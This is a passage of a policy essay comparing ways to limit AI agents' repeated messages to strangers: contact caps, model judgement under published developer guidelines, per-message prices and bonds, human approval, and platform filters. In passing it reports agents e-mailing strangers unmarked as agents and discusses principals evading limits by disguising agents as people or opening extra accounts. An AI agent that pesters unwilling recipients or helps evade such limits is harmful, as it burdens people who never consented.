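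Linking agents to people reduces anonymity, which Chan and colleagues warn can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers sometimes do in criminal investigations. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese national system along these lines. Businesses that deal with an agent don't learn who is behind it, but an authority with the legal power to identify that person can. Such a system protects a whistleblower's identity from an employer, but the state can still learn it.

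A recipient's mail program can enforce a cap without the principal's name, as long as it can match messages from the same principal. An intermediary could give each principal a different code for each recipient. The program would block the fourth unanswered message with the same code, and recipients couldn't compare codes to find out whom else the principal had written to.

All of this depends on agents using the system. The AI Village's agents sent their e-mails through Gmail's ordinary web page, where nothing marked them as agents. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging agents to use their own channels on online services by giving those channels looser rate limits than the human ones. But they leave open whether a service like e-mail could separate agents from other users. Until it can, a principal who wants to exceed the cap can present their agents as people.

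## Fixed caps compared with judgement, prices and recipient control

A contact cap does little if a principal can present its agents as people, and a fixed number may suit even an honest principal's case badly. Other measures could replace the restraint that effort used to provide: developers can train models to judge when to stop, someone can charge for each message, a human can approve every follow-up, or recipients and platforms can control what gets through. Any of these has to handle recipients who stay silent, recipients who refuse, hundreds of senders at once, senders with little money, and senders who cheat.

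### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under the current version, published on 22 January 2026, a stranger who receives an agent's e-mail is a "non-principal". Claude doesn't take instructions from non-principals but should "exercise good judgment regarding the interests and wellbeing of any non-principals where relevant". In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing that side's interests.

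Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions it takes unprompted than for those a principal requests, so a fourth message sent on Claude's own initiative needs more justification than one the principal ordered. When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider how many people the harm affects and whether they consented. It should basically never deceive anyone it deals with, which would rule out inventing a deadline.

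This guidance gives no number of attempts, and it might not stop an agent whose principal wants to persist. Anthropic asks Claude to follow a business's unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, but to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. An instruction to e-mail every prospect weekly until they answer has an obvious business reason, and each e-mail does very little harm. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Those codes set specific limits, such as the minimum width of a fire exit, but nobody has written a comparable code for contacting strangers.

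The constitution comes closest to addressing the problem of many senders when it describes Claude's decisions as more like policies than individual choices. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users making the same request and choose the best response to all of them. Although one applicant's fifth note to an employer seems harmless, the employer gets 1,000 of them if all 1,000 applicants for the job send one. But Anthropic uses this exercise mainly to judge how many users might misuse an answer. To apply it to follow-ups, a model would have to guess how many other agents were writing to the same person.

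OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which OpenAI last revised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that they should also consider the circumstances of the people they affect and follow relevant social and professional norms. That covers follow-ups in principle, but the norm about silence never had a clear stopping point, so a model that tries to follow it still has to choose one.

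OpenAI also wants agents to control their side effects, and in March 2026 it described them as filling in the details of a task on their own while carefully limiting what else they change in the world. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) had already asked models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's wishes, and to ask questions where appropriate. An agent could therefore ask at the start how often it should follow up.

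The new version makes the control of side effects a "user-level" principle, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi writes that it used to be a root-level principle, which only OpenAI can set, and that users can explicitly override user-level principles. The blog also reports an AI model's opinion that this changes little in practice. Still, the agent usually acts for the user, who benefits from extra messages, and the recipient has no say in whether the user relaxes the principle. OpenAI's rules about minimising harm remain, but the changes Infobae lists don't include a limit on messages.

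Judgement costs poor senders nothing, and a language model can usually recognise a refusal. It is weaker when the recipient is silent, because the model has to decide each time whether one more message is reasonable. A principal who dislikes a model's restraint can also switch to another model. Since 12 November 2026, the rules on deceptive operations in Anthropic's usage policy have forbidden one form of cheating, bots that pose as humans, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*.

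### A limit the principal can't freely raise

Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but it makes a good case for rules too. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and don't rely on the good sense of whoever follows them. It thinks they make most sense when mistakes have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

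One unwanted e-mail does little harm, but the other two conditions fit follow-ups well. An agent that sees only its own messages can't judge how full the recipient's inbox is. And if an agent will send more than three messages whenever its principal gives a good reason, the principal will soon learn to give one. Counting messages in a log is also much easier for an auditor than checking whether an agent used good judgement.

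A default cap could therefore let the principal lower the limit freely but raise it only with something the principal can't produce alone, such as the recipient's consent or proof that the recipient has a duty to reply. Anthropic already asks Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock new behaviour than about instructions to be more careful. But it also lets businesses that build on Claude switch off many defaults, so the cap would bind them only if the program that sends the messages enforced it.

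The worry that senders will treat a limit as a target matters less for agents than for debt collectors. In the earlier invented example, an agent that pays one cent a message would stop before sending a third message only if success were worth less than 28 cents. For nearly any other contact, a cap of three would reduce the number of messages rather than encourage more.

A fixed cap still gives the wrong result in unusual cases, as it did for the tenant with the broken boiler. It also ignores how much is at stake. Under the example's assumptions, which value the recipient's attention at 50 cents per message, nine messages are worthwhile for sender and recipient together if success is worth $500 to the sender, but only two if it is worth $10. A cap of three would block up to six worthwhile messages in the first case and allow one too many in the second.

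Anthropic also worries about rules that a model learns without an explanation. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when that wasn't in a person's interest, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. An agent that learned never to send a fourth message might similarly give up on the tenant and consider its job done. Developers can reduce that risk by explaining the cap to the model and having the sending program count the messages.

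### A price on each message

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, a 1992 paper by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, proposed that a sender's computer solve a puzzle before sending each e-mail. The puzzle is based on the message, the recipient's address and the time. Solving it takes a moderate amount of computation, but the recipient's computer can check the answer almost immediately. Each message to each recipient needs a new solution, so the sender can't reuse one answer for a million people. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, a computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day. Someone who writes five e-mails a day would hardly notice the delay.

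If the agent in the example had to pay 50 cents in postage for each message, on top of its usual one cent, it would stop after five messages instead of 13. The fifth message would bring in 65 cents on average, more than its 51-cent cost, but the sixth would bring in only 39 cents.

Five is also the best number for sender and recipient together, because the charge equals the cost to the recipient. If the money goes to the recipient, it covers the attention the messages take, worth $2.18 on average. Under the same charge, a sender with $500 to gain would send nine messages and one with $10 to gain would send two. These are also the best numbers for both sides together, and nobody else has to know what the contact is worth to the sender.

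Such a price is hard to set in computing time. If a processor costs five cents an hour to rent, a puzzle that costs 50 cents to solve would have to take ten hours. A company could solve thousands at once, while somebody with an old phone might wait days for one.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton made a similar objection in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard to restrain spammers who solved them on hijacked computers. The two answers were similar. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles this hard would prevent significant numbers of legitimate senders from sending as much e-mail as they did.

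Their evidence is about spam, which goes to enormous numbers of people. An agent that sends 13 tailored messages to one person is even harder to deter, because a ten-second puzzle would add almost nothing to its costs. Charging money avoids the hijacking problem unless criminals also steal the means of payment, but it requires a payment system that covers most mail.

Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable charge, the *attention bond*, in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). The recipient sets the amount a stranger must put up to have a message delivered, then decides after seeing the message whether to keep the money. A sender who expects the message to be welcome risks little, while someone with a useless offer should expect to lose the bond. Because senders know what they are sending, the bond shifts some of the sorting from recipients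 to them.

Bonds are harder to design for recipients who don't respond, because someone has to decide who gets the money. If it goes back to the sender, an agent can keep writing to people who ignore it at almost no cost. If the recipient keeps it, a sender can lose money because a welcome message arrived during a holiday. LinkedIn's paid messages to strangers, called InMail, use a simple version of the second approach. Each message uses up a credit, which the sender gets back only if the recipient accepts, declines or replies within 90 days, though the recipient doesn't receive the credit otherwise.

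A price alone can't enforce a refusal, because a 50-cent charge won't stop a sender with enough to gain. A pricing system also has to bar senders from contacting people who have refused, even if the senders are willing to pay.

The strongest objection to prices is that they favour the rich. If two people want the same job equally, but a dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer one, the richer applicant would pay up to $50 for success and the poorer one only $5. At one cent a message, the poorer applicant's agent would write eight times. With the 50-cent charge, her first message would cost 51 cents but be worth an average of only 50 cents to her, so her agent would send none, while the richer applicant's agent would send five.

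A bond helps her if the employer usually returns it. If the employer keeps the money half the time, each message costs her 26 cents on average, and two are worth sending. But she still needs the money up front, and an employer who profits from bonds has a reason to keep them.

### Approval for every follow-up

A rule could also require the principal to approve each follow-up before the agent sends it. This brings back some of the effort that limited human senders. If the principal spends 30 seconds reading the draft and values their time at $18 an hour, each approval costs 15 cents, and the agent in the example stops after seven messages instead of 13. If the principal has to spend five minutes writing something personal, the agent stops after three, as a human sender would.

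Approval loses most of this effect once it becomes routine. A principal who takes two seconds to press a button spends only one cent per message, and the agent sends 11. With 1,000 recipients, approval would still take up to 10,000 presses, or about five and a half hours. Most people would soon want a button that approves everything, and the cost per message would then return almost to one cent.

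Developers also have a commercial reason to keep such interruptions rare. Anthropic lists checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful.

Principals are more likely to think before approving a message if approval requests are rare and show the whole history. "Send this e-mail?" is easy to approve, but "She hasn't answered any of your last three messages. Send a fourth?" might make the principal feel the embarrassment that the agent doesn't. The principal could also have to justify a further message in writing, which takes more effort than a click and leaves a reason that somebody can check later.

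Even careful approval doesn't limit the total number of follow-ups a recipient gets when many people write to them. Requiring approval is fairer than charging senders, since poor senders have time too, but a rich principal can pay an assistant to approve follow-ups, and a dishonest one can have another agent approve them.

### Opt-outs, filters and sending limits

Recipients can refuse future messages with an opt-out link, but they have to opt out of each sender separately. Since 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users about 5,000 or more messages a day to put a one-click unsubscribe link in marketing e-mails. An agent that sends 200 a day doesn't reach that threshold.

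Platforms also limit how much each account can send. Gmail has long allowed 500 e-mails a day from a personal account and 2,000 from a paid business account. The agent in the example, which may write to 1,000 people up to 13 times each, could send all 13,000 messages from one personal account in 26 days, or from 26 accounts in one day. Such limits would slow an agent that e-mails thousands of strangers at once, but they do little to protect someone whom a single agent keeps pestering.

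A LinkedIn member who withdraws an unanswered invitation to connect can't send that person another for up to three weeks. LinkedIn also limits how many invitations a member can send in a week, but doesn't publish a fixed number. Not publishing the number makes it harder to send exactly as many invitations as the limit allows, but it also prevents an honest principal from setting its agent to stay below the limit.

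Filters deal better with many senders because they work at the recipient's end, where all the messages arrive. A language model could read an editor's unsolicited mail and show her only the few letters that matter. If this cut her cost per message from 50 cents to five cents, the best number of messages for her and the sender together would rise from five to nine. Good filters can therefore make more persistence acceptable, as well as blocking unwanted messages.

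Filters also make mistakes, and these probably fall hardest on unknown senders, who have no earlier correspondence to count in their favour. An institution could also use a filter to ignore people it owes an answer. If a filter discards a message without notifying the sender, an honest agent may think the recipient just hasn't replied, and try again. A clear rejection would stop an honest agent, but spammers would also learn from it which messages to disguise.

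### The case for letting agents in

Some researchers worry more that platforms will keep useful agents out. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that websites too often treat an agent acting for a person as if it were a malicious bot. They point out that agents could help ordinary people with tasks such as challenging unfair charges, while such help now mostly goes to those who can afford lawyers and personal assistants.

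They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, within the limits that would apply to them personally. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and whom they act for. If the person could have used the service anonymously, the agent need only show that somebody has authorised it. Platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. Any restriction must be suited to that aim and be the least restrictive way to achieve it, and its disadvantages must not outweigh its benefits.

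Pattison and colleagues write about access to websites and online services, not messages to strangers, so their principles are not straightforward to apply to follow-ups. The delegation principle lets an agent use a permission that the person it acts for already has, but it doesn't settle how far that permission extends. An applicant may send an employer a second note, so her agent may send it for her. It is much less clear that she was ever entitled to send a thirteenth, because hardly anyone tried and so nobody had to decide.

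Their test for restrictions is more useful here. A platform's ban on all messages from agents would fail it, because a limit on repeated messages is less restrictive and would prevent much of the same harm. A cap of three sales messages could pass, because opt-outs, though less restrictive, don't protect people who ignore messages they don't want. The same cap would probably fail if applied to the tenant with the broken boiler, since the harm to her outweighs the landlord's interest in being left alone.

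The platform could act before it received a flood of messages, because Pattison and colleagues accept evidence from safety tests that show a credible way for harm to occur, as well as from actual incidents. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia pages, and the site banned it after volunteer reviewers noticed. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers.

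Their examples of legitimate reasons for a restriction include server load, fraud and the privacy of third parties, but they don't expressly mention a recipient's time. American property law has a similar gap. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a man sent mass e-mails to tens of thousands of Intel employees. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim because he had neither damaged nor impaired its servers. A contact cap could pass the test only if recipients' attention counted as worth protecting in its own right.

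Pattison and colleagues rightly warn that a company may call a restriction a security measure when it really wants to shut out competitors or favour its own agent. A network that charges users to message strangers, for instance, gains customers if it blocks outside agents from sending such messages for free. A platform could more easily defend a published limit that also applied to its own agent.

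### Which remedies work together

The methods fail in different places.

| Method | Silent recipient | Refusal | Many senders | Poor senders | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's judgement | Uncertain | Usually recognises it | Can't see the total | Costs them nothing | Principal can switch models |
| Default cap | Stops at a known number | Needs a separate rule | Limits each sender only | Same allowance for all | Extra accounts |
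| Price or bond | Fewer messages, if silence costs money | Rich senders can pay to continue | Each message costs more, whoever sends it | Can shut them out | Stolen payment details |
| Human approval | Works if it takes thought | Human may notice it | Limits each sender only | Costs time, not money | Automatic approval |
| Recipient and platform control | Filters can count unanswered messages | Opt-outs work well | Filters can limit the total | Unknown senders may get lost | Extra accounts, disguised messages |

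An opt-out protects people who refuse further contact, and a cap extends that protection to people who stay silent. A limit on how many strangers an agent contacts covers cases that neither would prevent, such as the AI Village's Christmas e-mails. A model can also use judgement alongside these rules, stopping before the cap when a reply is discouraging, and the cap still applies if the model misjudges the reply.

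Approval and a charge largely duplicate each other, because both make messages more expensive for the sender. With a 50-cent charge and approval that takes 15 cents' worth of the principal's time, the agent in the example would stop after four messages, although five are worthwhile for the two sides together. Approval also adds little to the model's judgement if the human accepts whatever it recommends.

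A cap and a price work better in sequence than at the same time. Suppose everyone may send three free messages, and each one after that costs 50 cents. The sender with $50 to gain still stops at five messages, and the one with $500 to gain stops at nine. The poorer applicant, who would have sent nothing if every message cost money, now sends three. A recipient with a full inbox could reduce the free allowance for the day, so that 200 strangers couldn't all use it at once.

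However, the free messages make it worthwhile again to cheat by opening many accounts. A sender with 200 accounts gets 600 free messages if each account comes with three, but gains nothing from the extra accounts if every message costs 50 cents. The allowance, which lets poor senders take part, therefore works only if someone can tell that the 200 accounts belong to one principal. Charging from the first message works without identifying senders.
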